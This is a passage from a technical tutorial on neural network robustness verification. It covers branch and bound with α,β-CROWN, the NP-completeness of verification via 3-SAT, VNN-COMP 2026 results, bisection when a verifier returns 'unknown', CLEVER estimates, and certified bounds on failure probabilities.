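| Linear relaxation | $1.2-3e$ | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| Splitting both ReLUs | $1.2-2e$ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Splitting every undecided ReLU is impractical for large networks, since $K$ of them give up to $2^K$ cases. Branch and bound splits only where the linear relaxation fails to prove the property. At $e=0.5$, the relaxation gives a bound of −0.3 for the whole square, so the verifier splits the first ReLU. In the half where it is off, only the second ReLU's line reduces the margin, and the bound is 0.2, which proves the property there. In the half where it is on, the bound is still −0.3. Splitting the second ReLU in that half gives two parts with bounds of 0.2 each. The proof therefore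 needs three final parts instead of four, and the saving is much larger when a single bound covers millions of combinations.

The general loop looks like this.

```
run an attack; if it finds a failing input, return COUNTEREXAMPLE
parts = [the whole region]
while parts is not empty:
    if time is up, return UNKNOWN
    take one part P out of parts
    L = lower bound on the margin over P
    if L > 0:
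        continue                      # P is safe
    x = the input in P where the bound is lowest
    if the network fails at x, return COUNTEREXAMPLE
    split P in two and put both halves into parts
return PROVED
```

When a part has no undecided ReLUs left, a linear program finds the exact minimum of the margin over it. If that minimum is zero or less, the input where it occurs is a real counterexample. A loop that splits ReLUs and solves these last parts exactly will therefore reach a verdict, given enough time.

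### Splitting inputs or splitting units

The verifier can "split P in two" either by cutting the range of one input in half or by fixing one ReLU (a unit of the network) as on in one half and off in the other.

If we split the two-input network by repeatedly halving the range of $x_1$ and recompute the lines for each slice, four slices are enough for a proof at $e=0.5$. At $e=0.59$ it takes seven, and the number grows without limit as $e$ approaches 0.6, because the slice next to $x_1=e$ always contains a kink and has to get thinner. Splitting the ReLUs takes three parts for any $e$ below 0.6. But input splitting works whatever functions the network uses, and it is often faster when there are only a few inputs. With hundreds of inputs it becomes impractical, for reasons covered in the discussion of dimension.

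*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes tools that split inputs, units or both. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, can split inputs on small problems and splits units on larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits inputs and units at the same time.

A verifier that splits units also has to choose which unit to split next. The usual heuristics score each undecided ReLU by how much splitting it is expected to improve the bound, then split the one with the highest score. The choice affects only the running time, since any order of splits leads to a valid proof.

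α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Bosman and colleagues turned to for their larger networks, is essentially this loop with tuned CROWN bounds, on a graphics processor that can bound many parts at once. The β refers to how it uses the splits. Fixing the first ReLU as off tells us that $x_1+x_2\le 0$, but a backward pass that ends by setting each input to its worst end ignores this. If a later layer needed an upper bound on $x_1+x_2$, the square alone would give $2e$. For any $\beta\ge 0$, however,

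$$x_1+x_2\;\le\;x_1+x_2-\beta\,(x_1+x_2)$$

throughout that half, because the term we add is never negative there. With $\beta=1$ the right-hand side is 0, which is the best possible bound. The program tunes β together with the slopes α, and here too every allowed value gives a valid bound.

The program also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can use a mixed-integer solver of the kind that Tjeng and colleagues used. It also handles functions other than ReLU, including those in transformers.

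### Binary search inside the verifier

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses binary search within a single query. Along one sequence of on/off choices, starting from the whole region, the lower bound usually rises with each split because fewer unfixed ReLUs remain, and at some depth it turns positive. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every depth until then. Ren and colleagues skip some depths by fixing several ReLUs at once.

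Suppose the bound first turns positive after 13 splits. The ordinary loop computes 14 bounds, at depths 0 to 13. The exponential search tries depths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which shows that the bound turns positive between 8 and 16. Binary search then tries 12, 14 and 13, for a total of nine bounds. Afterwards the program puts the 13 parts it skipped, one for the opposite choice at each split, back on the list of parts it still has to handle.

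This search lacks the guarantee that bisection on the radius has. With some relaxations the bound can never fall after a split, but α,β-CROWN retunes its lines for each part and can get a worse bound than before. On four of five test networks, Ren and colleagues found that the bound never fell along at least 97% of the paths. On the fifth, a digit classifier with four layers of 256 ReLUs, this was true of only 72%. A positive bound proves its part safe regardless of the earlier bounds on the path, so a fall cannot produce a false proof. At worst, the search stops deeper than necessary and leaves extra parts to check.

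On 500 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, the version with binary search took about 4% less time on average than α,β-CROWN. A second version also uses the size of the bound to predict where the bound will cross zero. It saved between 17% and 29% of the time on average, depending on the network. In the best case it saved 45%, and in the worst case it was 17% slower. It proved 373 of the queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 364.

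Savings were limited even in the better version because each final part needs its own proof. If repeated splitting ends with $N$ final parts, there were $N-1$ larger parts above them, so skipping the larger parts can save only just under half of the total work. In bisection over sizes, by contrast, one proof at a large size makes proofs at all smaller sizes unnecessary.

### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

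Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once. But a method that could quickly decide whether one exists for every network would also make it possible to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, including thousands that people have tried for decades to solve efficiently.

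The second part has a short proof, which turns a logic puzzle into a robustness query. The puzzle is 3-SAT. It has $v$ variables, each true or false, and $c$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and write "not $x_i$" as $1-x_i$. Let the margin be

$$g(x)=\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\ell_1-\ell_2-\ell_3)\;+\;\sum_{i=1}^{v}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big),$$

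where $\ell_1,\ell_2,\ell_3$ are the three terms of a clause.

When all inputs are 0 or 1, a term of the first sum is 0 if its clause is true and 1 if it is false. A term of the second sum is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, peaking at 0.5 in the middle, so it penalises inputs that are neither true nor false. Neither sum can be negative, so the margin reaches zero only at an assignment that makes every clause true. The inputs between 0 and 1 are exactly those within 0.5 of the point where every input is 0.5. The margin at that point is $v/2$, so the network classifies it correctly. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when this network has a counterexample at size 0.5, and a verifier that was fast on all networks could quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

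The network needs only $c+2v$ ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses networks of the same size and design, but with two outputs instead of the single margin, to test verifiers on problems with known answers. It has 100 puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools got all 100 right within a limit of about 100 seconds each. Puzzles of this size are easy for modern logic solvers, so this result doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, which concerns how the time grows on the worst cases.

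Until recently, many researchers assumed the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT with $v$ variables takes time at least $2^{\delta v}$ for some fixed $\delta>0$. Together with the encoding above, it would have implied that worst-case verification time is exponential in the number of ReLUs. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

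Lower bounds on verification time that assume the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, though they may still be true. NP-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because the encoding alone proves it. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, which is the P versus NP question.

The refutation doesn't provide a faster verifier either. The encoding turns puzzles into networks, and using a new 3-SAT algorithm for verification would require turning networks into puzzles. That translation exists, but it would have to encode the network's arithmetic digit by digit, and the resulting puzzle could have far more variables than the network has ReLUs. A running time below exponential in the number of variables could still be exponential in the number of ReLUs. It can also be far from practical, since $2^{\sqrt n}$ is below exponential but grows faster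 than every polynomial.

### What verifiers solve in practice

The best public evidence on current verifiers comes from an annual competition, whose seventh round took place in Lisbon in July 2026. Researchers submit benchmarks, each a set of queries with time limits, and the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. The regular part had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries and 13 tools. The time limits for one benchmark should total no more than six hours, so a tool has between a few seconds and a few minutes for most queries.

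α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second was Vibecheck, with 92%, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, solved 79% and 78%.

The organisers also ran a baseline called SuperSimple, which never splits. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the query. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so branch and bound helps mostly with proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the queries that CROWN could prove without splitting. On one of these benchmarks, which has images in 100 classes, SuperSimple found all 33 of the counterexamples that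 α,β-CROWN found, but no proofs.

The share also varies widely between benchmarks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of them, as measured by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Networks | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 128 ReLUs | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
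| Images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Networks trained to be provable | seven-layer convolutional | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all queries. Without them, the share that α,β-CROWN solved drops from 94% to 91%.

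A network's size is a poor guide to how hard its queries are. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on a network with 138 million weights, but left more than a third undecided on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some queries on the large network let only one pixel change, which leaves most of its ReLUs fixed, while those on the transformers let all 3,072 input values change. The transformers also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these operations badly. Another tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 transformer queries, although it solved fewer than half of the queries overall. Its transformer result deserves some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack succeeded, so a false proof would be hard to detect among the rest.

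Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. These networks have five inputs, and when researchers first verified them, a query took anywhere from seconds to days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within about two minutes per query, and α,β-CROWN solved many in around two seconds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won the previous round, solving 2,575 queries on 16 benchmarks, but the two rounds are harder to compare because they used different sets of queries.

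While preparing one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers by a method that makes networks easier to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier reached no verdict on 5% of the 60,000 queries, and the share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. All queries for a given network tested the same size of change, which was probably far from the radius for many images, making those queries easy. Bisection moves towards the radius, so it should run into undecided queries more often than in this test.

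## Brackets when the verifier cannot decide

Ordinary bisection moves one end of the bracket after a proof and the other after a counterexample, but it has no rule for "unknown". A complete verifier returns "unknown" only when it runs out of time or memory, and with enough of both it would eventually reach a verdict. An incomplete method such as interval arithmetic returns the same loose bound however long it runs.

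The search program must handle an "unknown" result from the verifier, but it is easy to write a loop with only two branches, one for "proved" and one for everything else.

### Reading "unknown" as "not robust"

In the two-input network, interval arithmetic proves only that the margin is at least $1.2-4e$, so it certifies sizes $e$ below 0.3, although the true radius is 0.6. A two-branch search with this verifier goes as follows.

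| Step | Size tested | Lower bound on the margin | Verdict | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | unknown, read as "not robust" | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | proof | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | 0.375 | −0.3 | unknown, read as "not robust" | [0.25, 0.375] |
| 4 | 0.3125 | −0.05 | unknown, read as "not robust" | [0.25, 0.3125] |

With exact verdicts, four steps gave $[0.5625, 0.625]$. The bracket here, $[0.25, 0.3125]$, is just as narrow but does not contain the radius. The lower end is still valid because it was proved. The upper end has been wrong since the first step, and no counterexample ever supported it. Further steps would shrink the bracket toward 0.3. Rechecking both ends with the same verifier would not reveal the error, since interval arithmetic fails at 0.3125 every time.

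Treating "unknown" as "robust" would be worse. Interval arithmetic never returns a counterexample, so the lower end would rise towards 1 and the search would report a network as safe at sizes where it fails.

A two-branch search is harmless if it reports only the lower end of its bracket, as the search in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* does. *ProCerDCL* (2026) uses random sampling to check how compiler optimisation affects networks. It likewise reports only the largest tested radius with a positive verdict, because its undecided answers can fall on either side of the boundary.

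Elsaleh and colleagues treat time-outs as counterexamples in a different task, where this is also safe. They look for a small set of pixels whose values determine the network's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. The program tries to free groups of pixels, letting their values vary. If the verifier times out on a group, the program tries smaller groups, and it keeps a pixel fixed if the verifier can't prove that even that one can be freed. The final set may be larger than necessary, but it still determines the answer.

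Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, verify changes in properties such as brightness, where a single number describes the whole change. After an "unknown", their program splits the unproved range and tries a smaller piece. If it fails on a piece of a preset minimum size, it treats that piece as containing a counterexample. The range proved up to that point is certified, but the upper end of the bracket is only assumed.

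Leaving undecided cases out of the statistics also hides some of the uncertainty in the result. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) leaves out queries that exceed 45 seconds, which make up 1% to 5% of the total in its main experiments. If 5% of queries are undecided and 90% of the rest are robust, the robust share of all queries could be anything from 85.5% to 90.5%.

### Moving the two ends separately

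The fix is to raise the lower end only when the verifier finds a proof and to lower the upper end only when it finds a counterexample, so an "unknown" result moves neither end.

```
lo = 0
hi = distance from the original input to a known counterexample
undecided = []
while hi - lo > tolerance and time remains:
    choose a size e between lo and hi
    run the verifier at size e
    if PROVED:             lo = e
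    if COUNTEREXAMPLE at x: hi = distance from the original input to x
    if UNKNOWN:            add e to undecided
    remove sizes outside the bracket from undecided
return lo, hi, undecided
```

If the verifier is sound, the radius is never below `lo` or above `hi`, for the same reason as in ordinary bisection. Each new bracket lies inside the previous one, but it is no longer guaranteed to be half as wide, or even narrower.

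An "unknown" leaves the midpoint where it was, so the search also needs a rule for choosing the next size. Elsaleh and colleagues' search first tries the midpoint, then a quarter of the way up the bracket, then three quarters, then an eighth and seven eighths, and so on. This order moves the tests towards the ends, where verdicts tend to be easier to get. After any proof or counterexample, the search returns to the midpoint of the new bracket.

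We run this search on the two-input network with interval arithmetic and a weak attack that tries only the point $(e/2, e)$. The margin at that point is $1.2-1.5e$, so the attack finds a counterexample only when $e$ is at least 0.8.

| Query | Size tested | Lower bound on the margin | Margin at the attack's point | Verdict | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.45 | unknown | [0, 1] |
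| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.83 | proof | [0.25, 1] |
| 3 | 0.625 | −1.3 | 0.26 | unknown | [0.25, 1] |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.55 | 0.54 | unknown | [0.25, 1] |
| 5 | 0.8125 | −2.05 | −0.02 | counterexample | [0.25, 0.8125] |

The bracket is wide, but it contains 0.6. The next six queries produce only one verdict, a proof at 0.285. More queries cannot narrow the bracket beyond $[0.3, 0.8]$, because the two tools return "unknown" everywhere in between.

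Using the list of undecided sizes can save some of this effort. After query 5, the smallest undecided size is 0.4375, so bisecting between 0.25 and 0.4375 can locate where the verifier stops finding proofs. Two queries, at 0.344 and 0.297, raise the lower end from 0.25 to 0.297.

This shortcut assumes that a verifier that fails at one size will also fail at every larger one. That is true for interval arithmetic. But a verifier that splits the problem into cases may choose different splits at different sizes, so it can run out of time at 0.4 and still finish at 0.45. The proof at 0.45 then also covers 0.4. An "unknown" result applies only to one run of one tool, so testing larger sizes is sometimes worthwhile.

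In the example, the limiting gap between the two ends is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the loose bound and 0.2 from the weak attack. On a real network nobody knows the split, because it depends on the unknown radius. A better attack can lower only the upper end, so it cannot remove the part of the gap caused by a loose bound. Gaps are common in practice. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the radius of 1,000 digit images on a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, and even their faster version narrowed the bracket to 0.001 for only 185 of them before time ran out.

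### Bisection on a sufficient condition

The search that closed on 0.3 found the size at which interval arithmetic stops proving safety, and the error was to label that size the robustness radius. "Interval arithmetic proves size $e$ safe" is a sufficient condition for safety but not a necessary one, so the network may be safe even when the condition fails. In this network the condition holds below 0.3 and fails from there on, so ordinary bisection can locate the switch. Both ends of the bracket are correct bounds on the switching point, but only the lower end is also a bound on the robustness radius.

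*Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) uses this kind of search deliberately. Its image classifier is meant to have low confidence on inputs unlike its training data, such as random noise. The classifier estimates how typical an input is of the training images and of images in general. When the second estimate is much larger, the classifier spreads its confidence almost evenly over the $M$ classes.

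Each estimate is a sum of bell curves around fixed centres. If both kinds of image are equally likely beforehand, the confidence in any class, for any input within distance $R$ of a starting point, is at most

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1+M\,b(R)}{1+b(R)},\qquad b(R)=\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k \exp\!\big(-\max(d_k-R,0)^2/2\sigma_k^2\big)}{\sum_l \beta_l \exp\!\big(-(d'_l+R)^2/2\theta_l^2\big)}.$$

Here $d_k$ and $d'_l$ are the distances from the starting point to the centres for training images and for general images, $\sigma_k$ and $\theta_l$ are the widths of the curves, and $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_l$ are their heights. The numerator is computed as if the input moved straight towards every training-image centre at once, and the denominator as if it moved straight away from every general-image centre. As $R$ grows, the numerator never falls and the denominator shrinks, so $b(R)$ increases. Checking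 whether the bound is above 11% is therefore a monotone test, and bisection finds the largest $R$ for which the formula guarantees at most 11%.

A one-dimensional example shows why this $R$ can be too small. Suppose there are ten classes, a starting point at 0, one training centre at 4 with width 1, and one general centre at 1 with width 2, with both curves scaled to have area 1. The bound reaches 11% when $b(R)=0.1/8.9$, or about 0.011, at $R=0.67$. An input that moves from 0 towards the training centre also gets closer to the general centre, but the formula uses the distance that would result from moving away from the general centre. With the actual distances, the confidence stays at or below 11% up to a radius of 0.78, even if the underlying network is completely confident everywhere. Running the search for more steps only brings it closer to 0.67.

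A loose guarantee like this can still be useful. Meinke and Hein certified regions around 200 noise images for each of five datasets, then attacked nine other methods inside the same regions. On CIFAR-10, for eight of the nine methods and at least 90% of the noise images, the attack found an input on which the method was more confident than it typically was on real test images. Meinke and Hein's own classifier cannot fail this way inside those regions, because the formula covers every input in them.

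### The relaxation barrier

For a verifier that never splits the problem, bisection likewise converges to the largest perturbation size that its relaxation can verify. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how far this size can fall below the true radius. CROWN and many similar methods choose the straight lines that bound each ReLU quickly rather than optimally. These quick choices may have caused most of the looseness, in which case better ones would remove it.

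Salman and colleagues therefore computed the best result that any such method could reach. They kept all the valid lines for every ReLU and, layer by layer, solved one linear program exactly for each end of each ReLU's input range. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

They then used binary search to find the largest perturbation this optimal relaxation could certify for ten images from each of two datasets. On digit classifiers trained normally or adversarially, the distance to the nearest counterexample an attack could find was typically 1.5 to 5 times the certified size. The ratio was below 1.5 for digit classifiers trained to have provable bounds, and between 1.5 and 2 for all networks on CIFAR-10. The optimal relaxation was only slightly better than a faster one.

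These ratios include any weakness of the attack, but a second experiment helps to separate that from the looseness of the proven bounds. It measured bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong at or within a given distance of the original. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and proofs give an upper bound. Salman and colleagues also ran an exact mixed-integer solver, with a one-hour limit per problem. The table shows three of their results for a digit classifier with two layers of 100 ReLUs.

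| Training | Size of change | Attack, lower bound | Exact solver, range | Optimal relaxation, upper bound | Quick relaxation, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the normally trained network, the bounds from the attack and the optimal relaxation are 16.3 percentage points apart. The true share is at most 13.5%, so at least 12.9 of those points come from the relaxation. No better choice of lines for single ReLUs could have closed that part of the gap.

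The two-input network has the same barrier at 0.4, because the upper lines used to compute that figure are the best possible for each ReLU taken separately. α,β-CROWN gets past such barriers by splitting, but its search may not finish.

More recent work tightens the relaxation itself. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) does so for changes measured by Euclidean distance, where the allowed inputs form a ball. Ordinary bound propagation encloses the ball in a box and then bounds each ReLU over the box. Take $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the disc of radius 1, which equals

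$$-\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}-\frac{|x_1|+|x_2|}{2}.$$

The first term is already linear, so a linear lower bound only has to replace the second. Over the box, $|x_1|+|x_2|$ can reach 2, so the second term can fall to $-1$. On the disc, the sum is at most $\sqrt2$, so the term cannot fall below about $-0.71$. This raises the lowest value of the whole linear bound on the disc from about $-1.71$ to about $-1.41$, which is the true minimum. With $n$ inputs, the improvement is at most a factor of $\sqrt n$. When size means the largest change to any input, the region is already a box, so this gain disappears.

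In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) instead tighten the description of the ReLUs. They write each ReLU's input as $p-n$, where $p$ is its positive part and $n$ its negative part. The output is $p$, neither part is negative, and $pn=0$. Straight lines can only approximate that last condition. A semidefinite relaxation can include it directly because it introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities. It then requires the table of these variables to satisfy a matrix condition that every table of actual products satisfies. They also require every entry in the table to be at least zero. In an illustration with the same two ReLUs as our two-input network, this requirement rules out some output pairs that the older semidefinite relaxation allows.

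Their method matched the exact answer in 95% of queries on networks with two inputs and ten ReLUs. The relaxation stayed tight on most of the somewhat wider and deeper networks they tried, but all of these had random weights. Whether it is as tight on larger, trained networks is an open question.

The fast solver can stop at a local minimum, where the value may be too high to be a valid lower bound on the margin. Zhang and colleagues therefore check each result with a separate procedure, which currently requires solving a problem as large as the one the fast solver was meant to avoid. If a result fails this check, a search cannot use it to raise the lower end of a bracket.

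### Estimating the radius from sampled gradients

In 2018, exact verifiers could handle only very small networks. To measure the robustness of large ones, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a score called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It starts from the slope argument that gave the one-input network its lower bound of 0.1. If $g(x_0)$ is the margin at the original input and $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, no change to the input smaller than $g(x_0)/L$ can make the network fail.

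$L$ is difficult to find, and CLEVER only estimates it. The program draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computes the slope at each point, and keeps the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a probability distribution with a finite upper limit to those 500 values and uses that limit as its estimate of $L$. The score is $g(x_0)/L$, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

This gives the true radius on the two-input network. The slope is 2 in three quarters of the square and 0 in the rest, so sampling finds a slope of 2 immediately, and $1.2/2 = 0.6$. The method was also run on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

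However, the score is a heuristic estimate, and Weng and colleagues' results include cases where it is too high. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, they compared Euclidean scores with the distances of counterexamples found by an attack. When the attack aimed for the least likely class, the score was larger than the counterexample's distance for 25% of the images, so it was not a lower bound for those images. They note that the differences were fairly small. For two other ImageNet classifiers, the share was at most 4%. Under the largest-change measure, the score never exceeded the attack's distance on these three networks, but the average scores were less than a third of the average distances, so a score could be much too high without exceeding the attack's distance.

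Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the error can be arbitrarily large. His construction rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to the network. This hardly affects an image classifier, since images usually have 8-bit precision. But the rounded input is constant between jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every point, and the sampled slopes suggest that the network never changes its answer.

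The bound behind CLEVER does not allow jumps, so Goodfellow replaced them with very steep, narrow ramps. Suppose we do this to the two-input network and the ramps occupy a billionth of each input's range. There is then about a 99.9% chance that all 512,000 sample points miss every ramp. If they do, the estimated slope is zero and the score is the cap, which was 5 in Weng and colleagues' experiments. The network still fails at about 0.6, but the user could not tell this from the output. As Goodfellow pointed out, CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score is not guaranteed to be one.

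Six months later, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its inputs and can therefore compute slopes for the network without the rounding step. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, adding either coarse rounding or image compression, and the scores did not rise. For the class in second place, for example, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with rounding and to 0.115 with compression.

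This deals with rounding that the designer knows about. Training can also produce small, unintended steep regions, and random samples may miss those too. In a two-ended search, a CLEVER score can be used to choose which size to test first, but not to move either end.

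## Guaranteed intervals for failure probabilities and Lipschitz constants

The radius search works because a proof at one size also covers every smaller size. Some quantities we want to learn about a network are not thresholds of this kind. One is its failure probability, the chance that its output is wrong or unsafe when the inputs come from a known distribution. Bisection is possible here, since asking whether the probability is at least 50%, then at least 25%, and so on is a monotone test, but it is unnecessary. The natural way to answer each question is to bound the probability from both sides, and bisection adds nothing to those bounds.

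Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute the bounds directly. To bound a failure probability, their algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, starts with the interval $[0,1]$, which contains every probability, and one box that contains every possible input.

```
lo, hi = 0, 1
boxes = [the whole input space]
repeat:
    take the boxes with the highest probability out of boxes
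    for each box P among them:
        L, U = lower and upper bound on the margin over P
        if U <= 0:   lo = lo + probability of P    # fails everywhere in P
        elif L > 0:  hi = hi - probability of P    # right everywhere in P
        else:        split P in two and put both halves into boxes
    report lo, hi
```

This algorithm is branch and bound on the inputs, using CROWN to compute the bounds. In the radius search, a single counterexample was enough to lower the upper end of the bracket. But a single point has probability zero when the inputs are continuous, so this algorithm has to prove that the network fails throughout a box, which requires an upper bound on the margin as well as a lower one.

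The algorithm also needs the exact probability of each box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Boetius and colleagues can also handle mixtures and Bayesian networks, which describe how some inputs depend on others. They write correlated normal inputs as a linear function of independent ones and add that function to the network as a new first layer.

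### A small example

We return to the two-input network with margin $1.2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and draw both inputs uniformly from $-1$ to $1$. The network fails on 24% of this square. To keep the arithmetic simple, we compute the bounds with interval arithmetic and cut every undecided box into four in each round.

In the box where $x_1$ runs from 0.75 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.25, for example, $x_1+x_2$ is at least 0.75 and $x_1-x_2$ is at least 0.5. The margin is then at most $1.2-1.25=-0.05$, so the network fails everywhere in the box. The box covers 1/64 of the square, so the lower end of the interval rises by 1/64.

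| Round | Side of each box | Boxes tested | Proved right | Proved failing | Undecided | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 32 | 6 | 10 | 16 | [0.156, 0.406] | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 64 | 28 | 4 | 32 | [0.172, 0.297] | 0.125 |

Round 2 tests eight boxes and settles none of them. In six, the network is right on some inputs and wrong on others, so no method could have settled them without splitting them further. In the other two, which lie next to the centre of the square, the network is always right, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this because it only shows that the margin is at least −0.3.

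The width of the interval is the total probability of the undecided boxes. Splitting a box reduces the width only if a proof then decides at least one of the halves, so the width may not halve at each step as it would in bisection. How fast it shrinks depends on where the boundary between right and wrong lies and on how tight the bounds are. The width does halve in rounds 3 and 4, but round 4 has to test twice as many boxes as round 3.

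### Why the interval is valid, and when it closes

The boxes overlap at most along their faces, which have probability zero for continuous inputs, so no probability is counted twice. If every proof is correct, the boxes proved failing contain only failing inputs, so their total probability, `lo`, is at most the true failure probability $p$. The boxes proved right have a total probability of at most $1-p$, so `hi` is never below $p$. The user can therefore stop at any time and have a valid interval. Since `lo` never falls and `hi` never rises, each interval lies within the previous one.

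A false proof does less damage here than a wrong answer does in bisection, because it moves one end of the interval by no more than the probability of its box. The interval would no longer be certified, but if the box had probability 0.001, the interval could miss the true value by at most 0.001.

Boetius and colleagues also prove that both ends of the interval converge to $p$ under some conditions. As a box shrinks to a point, the bounds on the margin must converge to its exact value, as they do with both interval arithmetic and CROWN. The algorithm must eventually split along every input and return to every undecided box that has positive probability. The probability that the margin is exactly zero must also be zero. Otherwise there could be a whole region where the bounds approach zero from both sides and the boxes stay undecided however small they get. Shifting the threshold slightly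 avoids this, because a ReLU network has only finitely many flat pieces.

The splitting rule that worked best in the experiments doesn't meet these conditions, but a variant that splits the longest side every few steps meets them and performs comparably. Both rules give valid intervals, but only the variant's intervals are proven to shrink to zero width, and the proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

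Counting a network's failing inputs exactly can take very long. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this task is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, when each proposed solution is quick to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. It is also at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, since anyone who has the count also knows whether a solution exists.

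The proof matches each solution of a 3-SAT puzzle with exactly one failing input. The puzzle network we used to prove NP-completeness has the same property, so it has as many failing inputs as the puzzle has solutions.

Marzari and colleagues count failures exactly by treating the inputs as points on a finite grid. They use a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any that fail and any that don't. If it contains both, they halve the box and check both halves. On a small network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, this method finds 8,951 failures among 10,201 points, or 87.7%. They describe the method as intractable for even moderately large networks.

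### How fast the intervals narrow

Boetius and colleagues tested ProbabilityBounds on the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with inputs drawn uniformly from a region where a safety rule should hold. The table shows the certified intervals for the share of inputs that break the rule. The exact values come from ProVe_SLR, a program that counts failures.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
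|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
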